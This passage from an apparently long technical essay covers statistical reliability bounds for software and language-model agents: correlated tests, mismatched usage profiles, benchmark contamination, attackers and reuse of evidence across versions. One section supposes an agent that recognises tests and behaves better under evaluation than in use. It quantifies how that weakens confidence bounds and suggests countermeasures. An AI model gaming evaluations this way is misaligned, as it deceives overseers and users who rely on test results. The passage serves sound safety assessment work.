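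This method accounts for dependence that arises because runs share a task or scenario. It still assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and Milletarì and Kundu leave runs that violate this assumption to future work. If an agent remembers its previous attempt, the assessor needs a model in which one outcome affects the next.

### Conservative inference for correlated tests

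Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to such cases. They use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973, in which each outcome depends on the one before. The model has two unknowns. One is p, which is the same for every task in the sequence. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. For p to stay constant, a failure must follow a success with probability

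a = p(1 − λ)/(1 − p)

The chance of passing all n tests is then (1 − p)(1 − a)^(n − 1). If λ equals p, the outcomes are independent and the chance is (1 − p)^n. If λ is larger than p, failures cluster, with longer runs of passes between them. An agent with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. With λ = 0.5, the chance rises to 61%. With λ = 1, every outcome repeats the first, so the chance is 99.9% for any number of tests.

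The assessor must state beliefs about p and the probabilities that successive outcomes are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent. The 2022 method requires a full prior for p, while the later paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, requires only confidence θ that p is at most a target ε.

Let φ be the probability of positive correlation. After a clean record, the worst prior gives this probability to a system with p just above the required bound b and with λ = 1. Such a system is unacceptable, yet it is almost certain to pass. If φ is at most 1 − θ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the guaranteed confidence that p is at most b is

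θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

In the running example, the assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001 and wants to know whether it is at most 0.001. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, 1,000 tests without a failure guarantee 95.7% confidence. If the assessor allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, the guaranteed confidence falls to 92.3%.

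### How success can lower confidence

Additional clean tests do not close this gap. The guaranteed confidence peaks at 92.9% after about 2,200 clean tests, then falls back to 90% after about 6,900 and to 11% after 50,000.

Under the worst prior, a long clean record has two main explanations. An agent exactly at the target, with independent outcomes, has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests but less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000. The bad agent, whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, so a longer clean record is stronger evidence that the agent is the bad one.

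Salako and Zhao point to ordinary ways in which test results could seem perfectly correlated. All the tests may be too easy, or the oracle may miss the failures. In either case, more tests of the same kind would also show no failures.

In one application of the 2022 method, three assessors each gave each kind of correlation a probability of 5%. All three had a mean of 0.0001 for p, but their starting confidence that p was at most 0.0001 was 60%, 63% and 83%. In each case, the guaranteed confidence at first nearly matched the result under independence, then reached a peak and fell towards zero. It stayed close to the independent result longest for the most confident assessor. With a continuous prior of this kind, any positive φ eventually produces the decline.

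Weak initial beliefs can make testing useless from the start. If the assessor in the running example allows a 10% chance that test results are positively correlated, that possibility can account for all of the initial doubt about whether the system meets the target. The guaranteed confidence then falls with the first tests and is 89% after 1,000.

A belief that the system may have no faults prevents the decline, because a faultless system passes every test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* illustrates this with a simple nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults. With a 5% chance of positive correlation, the guaranteed confidence that p is at most 0.0001 would rise towards 93% and stay there. Such a belief is hard to defend for a language model, so an agent's assessor has to find other evidence against the bad explanations, for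 example by planting known failures to check that the oracle catches them.

### Why one failure can help

A single isolated failure rules out perfect correlation, because the outcomes are no longer all the same. The worst prior has to move to a weaker correlation, which makes a long run of successes less likely. Suppose the assessor is also sure that p is at least one in a million, the lower limit used earlier for a record with one failure. The guaranteed confidence that p is at most 0.001 is then:

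| Tests | No failures, independence assumed | No failures, 5% chance of positive correlation | One isolated failure, 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 87% | 77% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 71% | 93% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 11% | 98% |

In a long test, unlike a short one, a failure is evidence not only that the agent is less reliable but also that the tests can make it fail and that the oracle can detect the failure. Still, a tester who shows by other means that the tests are independent can be over 99.9% confident after 20,000 clean tests, compared with the 93% that one failure allows while correlation remains in doubt.

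In this example, confidence after a few failures peaks near 99% and falls to 60% after 100,000 tests, because the worst prior can have a stronger correlation as the record grows. The later paper's description of confidence as eventually approaching certainty is therefore too optimistic here. The paper also shows that if the belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief in the target, a single failure keeps the guaranteed confidence at zero, however many successes follow.

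### When assuming independence is still cautious

Doubts about independence make little difference in short tests. After 100 clean tests in the running example, the guaranteed confidence is 90.8% under independence and 90.3% with a 5% chance of positive correlation. An agent with a p of 0.001 would usually pass all 100 tests even if they were independent, so positive correlation can do little to raise its chance of a clean record. Doubts about negative correlation, in which a failure makes the next failure less likely, also have almost no effect on the confidence after a clean record.

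After a long run of tests without a failure, even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the probability of failure. In one example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% upper bound of 0.000047 if the tests are independent. A 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated raises the bound to about 0.1.

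Assuming that test results are independent can also make the bound too cautious. Suppose testers split real use into 50 equally common kinds of task and test each kind exactly 20 times, with a fresh task each time. For a given failure probability p, seeing no failures is then at most as likely as it would be with 1,000 purely random draws, because the quotas guarantee that every kind is tested. The ordinary bound is therefore safe, though slightly too high.

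Assuming independence is also cautious when an assessor knows the failure probability p and is predicting how the system will perform in future use. If failures cluster, their expected number stays the same, but a run with no failures becomes more likely, as in the rise from 37% to 61% above.

### Whole episodes as the unit of testing

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the usual independence assumptions "untenable" for language-model agents, because identical instructions may produce different plans and each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it.

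If the model, its settings and its starting state do not change, separate runs of the same instruction are independent draws from the same distribution. The plans may differ from run to run, as the results of dice throws do, without making the runs dependent.

An agent that misreads a file at step 3 will probably make related errors at steps 4 and 5, so 50 steps are not 50 independent tests. The assessor can instead count the whole episode, from the user's request to the final result, as one test, and the steps within it may then depend on each other in any way. Salako and Zhao note that independence is a reasonable assumption when the software and its surroundings return to the same state between tasks. Their later paper allows a whole sequence of inputs to count as one execution.

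The reset between runs has to be thorough. Zhou and colleagues start every run in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the working environment with its own files and agent session. But the containers can still access the public internet, so a change to an outside website could affect many runs at once. A reset also doesn't remove the dependence caused by a biased judge or by attempting one task 20 times.

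Bensalem and colleagues suggest statistical methods that tolerate dependence, such as martingale bounds, which allow the chance of failure at each step to depend on everything that came before. These methods could help monitor an agent during a long job. They say nobody has yet adapted them to the layered safety checks they propose for agents. To decide whether to accept an agent, it is simpler to treat each whole episode as one test, provided the agent also starts afresh between episodes in real use.

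If an agent keeps its memory between tasks when in use, resetting it after each test task would hide failures that build up in its memory. Each test episode must instead run from one memory reset to the next. Suppose an agent keeps its memory for a working week of 50 tasks and then loses it. The 1,000 test tasks then amount to only 20 independent weeks. If none of those weeks contains a dangerous failure, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of one in a week is at most 13.9%. To bring that bound down to 1%, they would need 299 weeks without a dangerous failure, or 14,950 tasks.

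## When tests differ from real use

A confidence bound holds only for the distribution the testers drew their tasks from. The calculations so far rely on the assumption that this distribution is the operational profile. Benchmarks, old logs and invented test cases rarely match the profile exactly, so the assessor also needs an argument about how much real use can differ from the tests.

### How far a bound carries over

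Let P_test(x) be the frequency of task x in testing. As before, P(x) is its frequency in use and q(x) is the agent's chance of failing on it. The failure probability in use is then

p = Σ P(x) · q(x) = Σ [P(x) / P_test(x)] · P_test(x) · q(x)

If the ratio in brackets never exceeds 5, p is at most five times the failure probability under test conditions. It reaches that limit if the agent fails only on tasks that are five times as common in use as in testing. The 1,000 clean tests in the running example gave a bound of 0.3%, so the bound for use is 1.5%. Lowering the bound for use to 0.3% takes about 5,000 clean tests.

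In practice, nobody can compare the frequencies of single tasks, but a firm can compare the frequencies of kinds of task, such as refunds and password resets, by counting them in its logs. The argument still works if we also assume that the tests of each kind resemble the real tasks of that kind.

The ratio has no limit for tasks that occur in use but never in testing. Suppose that 2% of real requests arrive in a language that no test used. The agent could fail on every one of these requests without changing the test counts. If the other 98% have the same mix as the tests, the lowest upper bound on the failure rate that the assessor can defend is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.003, or 2.3%. A million more failure-free tests in the other languages could not bring it below 2%. If the assessor does not know how common the untested requests are, the counts give no useful bound. Zhao makes the same point about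 reweighting, which can correct for tasks that were too rare in testing but cannot replace missing observations.

### Fifty unusual tasks

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 clean tests were routine and 50 were unusual, the same mix as in the owner's use. The owner's bound is 0.3%. A second firm wants to rely on the same tests, but half of its tasks are unusual.

An assessor can bound each kind of task separately. For 95% confidence that both bounds hold at once, each may have a 2.5% chance of error:

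- routine tasks: 1 − 0.025^(1/950) = 0.39%
- unusual tasks: 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%

The second firm's bound is the average of the two, about 3.75%, and almost all of it comes from the unusual tasks. The ratio argument gives a slightly lower figure, because unusual tasks are ten times as common at the second firm as in the tests, and ten times 0.3% is 3.0%. Separate bounds have the advantage that the same pair serves every mix of the two kinds:

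| Share of unusual tasks in use | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39% |
| 5% | 0.72% |
| 20% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 3.75% |
| 100% | 7.1% |

At 5%, the pooled bound of 0.3% is better because the tests match real use, so the assessor doesn't need to split them.

Unusual tests would help the second firm much more than routine ones. Another 10,000 clean routine tests would lower its bound only from 3.75% to 3.57%, while another 551 clean unusual tests would lower it to 0.5%.

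Statisticians often summarise a reweighted sample by its effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the second firm, each unusual test has a weight of 10 and each routine test a weight of 0.53, so the 1,000 tests count as 190. A bound computed from 190 clean tests would be 1.6%, which is too low. An agent that fails on 5.8% of unusual tasks and on no routine ones has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, yet it would fail on 2.9% of the second firm's tasks. As with repeated runs, the effective sample size is only a rough guide when no test has failed.

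### Reliability for a particular user

The two firms use the same agent and have the same test results, but one can claim a bound of 0.3% and the other only about 3%. Zhao concludes that reliability applies only to a specified group of users and their conditions of use, and that a model cannot have a permanent reliability score.

Users with the same tasks can still phrase them differently. Zhao therefore describes use in two layers: how often each task arises, and how often a given group of users phrases it in each possible way. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of formally worded requests and 2% of informal ones. Then p is 0.29% at a firm where 10% of requests are informal and 1.24% at a firm where 60% are, even if both firms have the same tasks.

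Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues changed the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points by reformatting prompts without changing their meaning. Each prompt included a few worked examples. The experiment shows that format can matter, but not how often real users choose the formats that fail.

Users also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao describes research on the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families that sorted answers into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. In an invented example, an older model answers 50% of questions correctly, avoids 35% and gets 15% wrong, while a newer one answers 65% correctly, avoids 5% and gets 30% wrong. A user who needs an answer every time counts avoided questions as failures, so the failure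 rate falls from 50% to 35%. For someone who can look elsewhere but would act on a wrong answer, only wrong answers are failures, and the rate doubles from 15% to 30%.

The raters may also be different people from the users. If a developer hires raters in one country and sells the service in another, the failure rate reflects the raters' standards. Zhao wants a reliability claim to specify both groups.

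The main difficulty in practice is that few firms know their own profile well. Logs contain few examples of rare tasks, privacy rules limit what a firm may keep, and users who leave feedback are not typical. As one remedy, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. If the second firm knew only that between 5% and 20% of its tasks were unusual, it could take the worst end of the range and claim 1.7%.

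Zhao presents this as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole, and limits it to language-model services. A profile for an agent would also have to cover the state of its environment, the tools it can access, its permissions and how often people intervene.

### Task areas, weights and sets of priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues turned part of this programme into a statistical method called HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for hierarchical imprecise probability. It works upwards through three levels. Narrow task areas, such as basic Python and data-science Python, belong to domains, such as coding and reasoning, and the domains together make up the model's whole use.

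Within a domain, the areas share a prior, so results in one affect the estimate for another. The prior has a mean μ, the success rate the assessor expects in the domain, and a strength ν, which measures how closely the areas cluster around that mean. For fixed values of μ and ν, an area with C successes in N tests has a posterior mean success rate of

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 0.9 and ν is 50. An area with 6 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 85%, because the prior counts for more than the tests. An area with 600 successes in 1,000 tests gets 61%. HIP-LLM gives μ and ν their own priors and updates those too. It treats different domains as independent, so a good record in coding has no effect on the estimate for law.

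Statisticians call this borrowing partial pooling. It makes the estimates for small areas more stable, but it is not always conservative. In the running example, the 950 clean routine tests would make the unusual tasks look safer than their own 50 tests can show. How much safer depends largely on the prior for ν, since two areas provide little information about how much areas tend to resemble each other.

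A domain's success rate is the average of its areas' success rates, weighted by each area's share of the domain's tasks in real use. The model's overall rate is the same kind of weighted average over domains. A user with a different mix of tasks can change the weights and reuse the same test results.

The word "imprecise" refers to the priors. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's parameters instead of single values, and the method reports the range of answers that results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that shows 3 heads in 10 tosses. An ordinary assessor might choose a beta prior with both parameters equal to 2, which gives a posterior mean of 36% for heads. If both parameters can lie anywhere between 1 and 3, the posterior mean lies between 29% and 43%. (The range printed in the paper, 31% to 38%, is too narrow.)

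The lower end of such a range is less conservative than the worst case in CBI, because HIP-LLM varies only the parameters of one family of smooth curves, while CBI does not restrict the shape of the prior. Its experiments also covered only 160 combinations of parameters per domain, so the true range for that family may be somewhat wider than the reported one.

### What the experiments found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The coding domain consisted of two sets of Python problems, MBPP and DS-1000, on which every model scored between 42% and 50%. The reasoning domain consisted of BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions from high-school reading tests).

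GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of those in RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even, at 90% and 84%. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H in the reasoning domain. The observed success rates imply the following figures, where the last two columns give the chance of ten correct answers in a row:

| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o, one task | Sonnet 4.5, one task | GPT-4o, ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks |
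|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% | 26% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% | 4% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% | 0.5% | 19% |

The two models are nearly equal for a user whose questions resemble BoolQ, but for a user whose questions resemble RACE-H, Sonnet 4.5 is almost 40 times as likely to complete ten tasks without a mistake. An average over both datasets would misstate the difference between the models for both users.

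The overall comparison of the four models is less dependable. It weights coding at 15% and reasoning at 85%, in proportion to the sizes of the datasets, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are a stand-in for real use. They rank GPT-4o second, but with these weights, the success rates in their table put it last, at about 68%, while the other three models are at 80% or 81%.

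They also ran simulations with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With small samples and the correct weights, HIP-LLM's posterior medians were slightly low, at 57.4% to 58.2%, and its widest 90% interval, 54.5% to 61.0%, contained the true rate. With larger samples, two of the printed ranges of medians lie partly or wholly outside their 90% intervals, which is impossible. The simulations therefore do not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than the simpler methods they compared it with.

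The experiments sent every question separately to meet HIP-LLM's assumption that each task starts in a fresh session. To see how memory might affect the results, the researchers also put 300 BoolQ questions through one continuous session, which had built up about 200 kilobytes of conversation by the end. They then recalculated the results with BoolQ success rates of 94% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%, and found that the estimates shifted smoothly. This recalculation still treats the tasks as independent, so it does not test what happens when one mistake leads to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents with memory from the method's scope.

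### Dividing the input space into cells

Researchers had tried a finer division on classifiers, which assign each input, such as a camera image, to a category. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the whole space of inputs into small cells. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

p = Σ (frequency of the cell in use) × (misclassification rate within the cell)

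A cell's misclassification rate measures local robustness, provided the assessor compares the classifier's answers with the correct label. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, because small changes to an image never alter its answer, but it is not reliable.

Suppose that three cells make up 70%, 29% and 1% of use, and that their misclassification rates are 0.01%, 0.1% and 20%. Weighted by use, these rates give a p of 0.24%, and the rarest cell accounts for 85% of it. If a user meets that cell in 5% of cases instead of 1%, and meets the most common cell in 66% instead of 70%, p rises to about 1%.

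The method has four steps, which Dong and colleagues demonstrate on a set of labelled points in a square:

1. They choose the size of the cells. Points with different labels were at least 0.004013 apart, so cells with sides of 0.004 should each have only one correct label. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
2. They estimate how often each cell occurs in use by fitting a smooth density to the observed points.
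3. They draw random inputs within each cell and count the misclassifications.
4. They add up the products, and combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper bound.

The second step assumes that the data came from real use. Dong and colleagues point out that this is often false, because developers tend to collect training data with similar numbers of examples in each category. A set with as many pictures of ambulances as of cars would give ambulances far too much weight in the sum.

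The third step needs a correct label for every cell, but most cells contain no data. The researchers assign each empty cell the label that the classifier itself gives most often to random inputs there. This can be optimistic, because if the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, its measured misclassification rate is zero. The effect matters most in the rare conditions that testing has not reached. For cells that contain points with different labels, the researchers cautiously set the misclassification rate to 1.

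The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and with 250 cells along each, the total would have about 1,880 digits. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore compress the data to a smaller set of features, estimate frequencies there, and check a random sample of regions around known images. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out images unlike any in the dataset.

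Cells are even harder to define for language. Two images that differ by a few faint pixels nearly always show the same object, but "refund the order" and "do not refund the order" differ by two words and call for opposite actions. Zhao warns that two requests with similar mathematical representations are not necessarily the same task.

### Popov's criticism of pooled driving miles

CBI for self-driving cars counts miles regardless of where the car drove them. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that such "black-box" methods can be too optimistic even if the cars have no accidents. For example, a fleet could drive most of its test miles on quiet motorways and then be used in heavy city traffic.

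The alternative is a model with a separate accident probability for each driving condition and an estimate of how often each condition occurs. Popov gives an invented example with five conditions. Before the test, the assessor expects the worst condition to make up 10% of driving and to have an accident probability of 0.66% per mile. Five cars then drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. After the test, the expected accident probability in that condition falls to 0.47%, but its expected share of driving rises to 23%.

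The assessor's confidence that the accident probability on a random mile is at most 0.3% changes as follows:

| Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 82% |
| Pooled miles, full prior | 91% |
| Pooled miles, CBI as Popov calculates it | 93% |
| Five separate conditions | 76% |

A clean record thus lowers confidence in the five-condition model and raises it in both pooled calculations.

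However, the CBI figure of 93% cannot be right. CBI has to allow for the full prior in the second row, so its worst case cannot be above 91%. The 93% figure matches a calculation that places the whole 82% belief at an accident probability of 0.1%, although the assessor believes only that the probability is at most 0.3%. As in the earlier CBI examples, clean results cannot raise the guaranteed confidence in the assessor's starting limit, so that confidence stays at 82%. Popov's criticism still holds because 82% is above 76%, but the gap is 6 percentage points rather than 17.

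The fall to 76% comes from the change in the profile. In the five-condition model, the mean accident probability rises from 0.229% to 0.245% per mile, but it would have fallen to 0.195% if the assessor had kept the original shares of driving and updated only the accident probabilities. Updating the shares is justified if the cars went where customers will take them, because the test miles are then evidence about future use. If the testers deliberately sent the cars to difficult roads, the extra miles there are not evidence of how often customers will use those roads, and the assessor should keep the original shares.

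If the test miles are random draws from future use, the pooled count gives a valid bound on the average risk, however much conditions vary from mile to mile. Popov's argument that pooling implicitly treats every mile as equally risky is therefore too strong for a bound based on counts. The bound fails when the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in future use, and Popov is right that a matching mix is hard to justify and harder to enforce, especially early in deployment.

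The two kinds of model also make opposite assumptions about whether miles in one condition are evidence about another. In the five-condition model, clean miles in rain do not change the assessor's beliefs about snow. Popov shows that the pooled model is equivalent to updating beliefs about each condition as if the car had driven all its miles in that condition. A realistic assumption probably lies between these two, because one fault in a car's software can cause accidents in several conditions. Popov proposes to model that dependence but leaves open how an assessor would choose its strength.

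The agent's owner should record the kind of each test task, not only the total. The owner can later pool the counts for each kind but can't recover them from a total. Separate counts also show which kinds need more tests when the agent moves to a new setting.

### Attackers who choose the tasks

In all these cases, a better sample of real use would fix the mismatch between tests and use. It would not be enough against attackers, who look for inputs on which the agent fails. There is no limit on how much more often such inputs can appear in use than in testing, so multiplying a bound by that ratio gives no useful result.

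Repeated attempts help even an unskilled attacker. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the upper bound from 1,000 tests without a failure, then 1,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker learns from each failed attempt and so needs fewer.

An owner who knows that at most 1% of tasks come from attackers can count all of them as failures, which raises the bound from 0.3% to 1.3%. But that share may grow as soon as someone finds an attack that works. Tests by hired attackers measure how well the agent resists those people, with the time and methods they had. Zhao recommends supporting a security claim with worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning, which considers the attacker's best response to each defence. In the running example, this reasoning might lead the owner to remove the agent's permission to delete databases, so that the claim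 no longer depends on how the agent responds to a malicious request.

### Benchmarks that the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test tasks, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then pass by recalling an answer it could not have worked out. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that repeated use of similar data inflates scores over time.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark, but 40% of the tasks were in its training data and it is certain to pass those. Its success rate on the new tasks is (0.90 − 0.40)/0.60, or 83%. Contamination also weakens the evidence from a record with no failures. If a model passes 1,000 tests but 400 were contaminated, only 600 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If 900 were contaminated, the bound rises to 3%.

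This correction assumes that the assessor knows what share of the tasks is contaminated and that the remaining tasks still represent real use. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to work out that share. An assessor can avoid the problem for one round of testing by writing new tasks after training has ended, or by taking tasks from private logs that the developer never had. Once the developer has seen those tasks, they can end up in the next model's training data.

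### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Ordinary software has done this. In 2015, American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Repeating the same kind of test any number of times would have given the same clean result. Navaie warns of the same possibility in an advanced model, where a pass could itself be a sign of deception.

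The effect on a bound depends on how often the agent recognises tests. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises, and suppose that it never fails on those and never mistakes real use for a test. If f is its failure probability in use, its chance of failing a test is (1 − r) · f. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on f is therefore 0.3% divided by 1 − r:

| Share of tests recognised | 95% upper bound on failure probability in use |
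|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.9% | none |

The shares in this table are assumptions, not measurements of any current model. The table also assumes that the agent recognises tests of dangerous behaviour no more often than other tests. These tests may be easier to recognise, because testers often have to stage them with invented companies and files. If the agent recognised every staged emergency and no routine task, r would be low on average, but the tests would provide no evidence of how the agent behaves in real emergencies.

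CBI also gives weaker guarantees when the agent might recognise tests. In the running example, an assessor who was 90% sure before testing that p is at most 0.0001 could be 95.7% confident afterwards that it is at most 0.001. If the assessor assigns half of the remaining 10% to an agent that recognises every test and exceeds that limit in use, the guaranteed confidence falls to 92.3%. A 5% chance of perfectly correlated tests gives the same figure, because in both cases a bad agent passes every test. The clean record also raises the probability of recognition from 5% to about 5.7%. If such an agent might fail on every real task, the worst-case mean of p is also about 5.7%, compared with 0.014% without the possibility of recognition.

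More tests of the same kind cannot remove that doubt. Testers can reduce it by making the tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by replaying real requests in a copy of the system. They can also observe the agent in real use while a person or a separate program blocks dangerous actions, and count each blocked action as a failure.

The owner can also compare rates of minor mistakes, which are common enough to measure in both tests and real use. If the agent makes minor mistakes on 20 of 1,000 test tasks and on 50 of its first 1,000 real ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The agent might have recognized the tests, seen them in training or faced a different mix of tasks in real use, but in each case the owner should stop relying on the 0.3% bound. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the bound holds, since an agent could behave differently only when the stakes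 are high.

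## Evidence from earlier versions and other settings

Suppose the agent passed its 1,000 tests last month, but its supplier has since replaced its language model and the owner has not tested the new version. Counting the old tests in full would assume that the update did not make the agent less reliable, while discarding them would waste evidence about a closely related system.

### Proven-in-use arguments

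A proven-in-use argument uses a system's past operation as evidence that it is dependable. Its premises are that the system and its use have not changed and that somebody would have noticed any failures. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They see some merit in the complaint that this condition is too strict. A small change can make a system far less reliable but rarely does, so the old evidence keeps part of its value, though it is hard to say how much.

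An AI service seldom satisfies the first premise for long. The system consists of the model, the owner's written instructions to it, its tools and any filters around it, and changing any of these creates a new version. Suppose the owner changed one of them after every 200 of the 1,000 tasks. The 1,000 tasks without a failure still give an upper bound of 0.3% on the average p of the five versions, but the owner is about to use only the fifth, whose own 200 tasks give a bound of 1.5%.

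Some evidence from earlier versions can still apply if part of the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's accident rate may stay roughly constant while its machine-learning software evolves, if a separate, unchanging safety system prevents most accidents. They call this a first approximation, because new software makes different mistakes and the safety system may be worse at catching them. Fixed code that blocks deletions might play the same role in the agent.

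The second premise concerns the task mix, which the previous section covered. An update to the agent can also change which tasks customers send it. For example, if the agent gains access to a payment tool, customers will start sending it payment tasks, which earlier records don't include.

The third premise is less likely to hold in use than in testing, because usually nobody checks every outcome. If users report only one dangerous failure in ten, 10,000 tasks without a report provide about as much evidence as 1,000 checked tests. Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the monitor, using data from before it intervened. Ideally, the operator would log every decision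 with its inputs, the driving conditions and the software version. A similar log for the agent would let its owner separate the record by version later.

### Conservative inference for two versions

Regulators often ask whether a new system is at least as safe as an old one. In the United States, some medical devices need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody seemed to have defined such ideas in terms of probability.

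In the two-version form of CBI by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states two beliefs: confidence θ that the old version's p is at most a target ε, and confidence φ that the new version's p is no higher than the old one's. The question is how confident to be that the new version's p is at most a weaker bound b. If φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst prior has three points:

- Both versions are exactly at the target, with probability φ + θ − 1.
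- Both versions are just above the bound, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just above the bound, with probability 1 − φ.

Only the first point supports the claim. Tests of the old version without failures make the second point less likely, because a version above the bound would probably have failed by now. An almost perfect old version would pass all of these tests, so only tests of the new version can make the third point less likely. If φ is at most 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

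As with a single version, the guaranteed confidence is G/(G + B), where

G = (φ + θ − 1) · (1 − ε)^(n_old + n_new)

B = (1 − θ) · (1 − b)^(n_old + n_new) + (1 − φ) · (1 − s)^n_old · (1 − b)^n_new

Here n_old and n_new are the numbers of clean tests of each version, and s is the smallest p that the assessor considers possible. In the running example, θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0001, b is 0.001 and the old version has passed 1,000 tests. If s is one in a million, the results are:

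| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Guaranteed confidence before any new tests | New clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.7% | 0 |
| 99% | 94.5% | 110 |
| 95% | 89.9% | about 850 |
| 80% | 73% | about 2,180 |

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to cars, again with 90% belief that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches the human fatality rate. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If confidence that it is no worse is 99%, it needs about 19 million miles, and if that confidence is 80%, it needs about 170 million (177 million by their formula). All these figures are for matching the human rate, although one sentence in the paper describes the claim as being 100 times safer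 than humans.

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two assessments start from different beliefs. The assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its target, but knows about the new one only through the comparison. Ignoring the old record would increase the number of new miles needed, since the same formula with no old miles requires 79 million at 99% confidence and 194 million at 80%. The old record reduces the requirement by about 60 million miles in the first case but only 17 million in the second.

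The old tests help more if the assessor also has direct evidence about the new version. Suppose the agent's assessor is 90% sure that each version, considered separately, meets the target, and 95% sure that the new one is no worse than the old one. By a formula from Salako and colleagues, the new version then needs 582 clean tests for 95% confidence, compared with 830 if it had no predecessor, so the 1,000 old tests replace about 250 new ones.

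*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* reports a similar exchange rate between old and new evidence for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Its assessor is 80% sure that the car meets its reliability target in each season and 90% sure that summer is no worse, because hazardous scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of driving. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or about 160 by the formula from Salako and colleagues. The paper's guaranteed confidence of 89.9% after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios is too high, since one of the priors that fit the stated beliefs gives only 84.7%. The paper leaves updates to the system itself for future work.

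### How a long clean record can hurt the new version

More tests of the old version can lower the guaranteed confidence. In the running example, with 95% confidence in the update and no tests of the new version, the guaranteed confidence peaks at 92.0% after about 2,900 clean tests of the old version. It falls to 86% after 10,000 tests and to 11% after 50,000.

The cause is similar to that of the decline seen when tests may be correlated. A very long clean record is stronger evidence for an almost perfect old version than for one exactly at the target, and the worst-case prior always pairs an almost perfect old version with an unacceptable new one. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. In their car example with 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs the fewest miles, about 160 million, when the old one has driven about 360 million. As the old version's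 mileage increases past that point, the number of miles required of the new version rises without limit.

The assessor's statement allows for the belief that an excellent old version makes its successor inadequate. Few engineers believe this, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object, but a milder form is reasonable, because the better the old version is, the more room there is for its replacement to be worse. An assessor who finds the result absurd has to state a further belief and give evidence for it.

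### What "no worse" means

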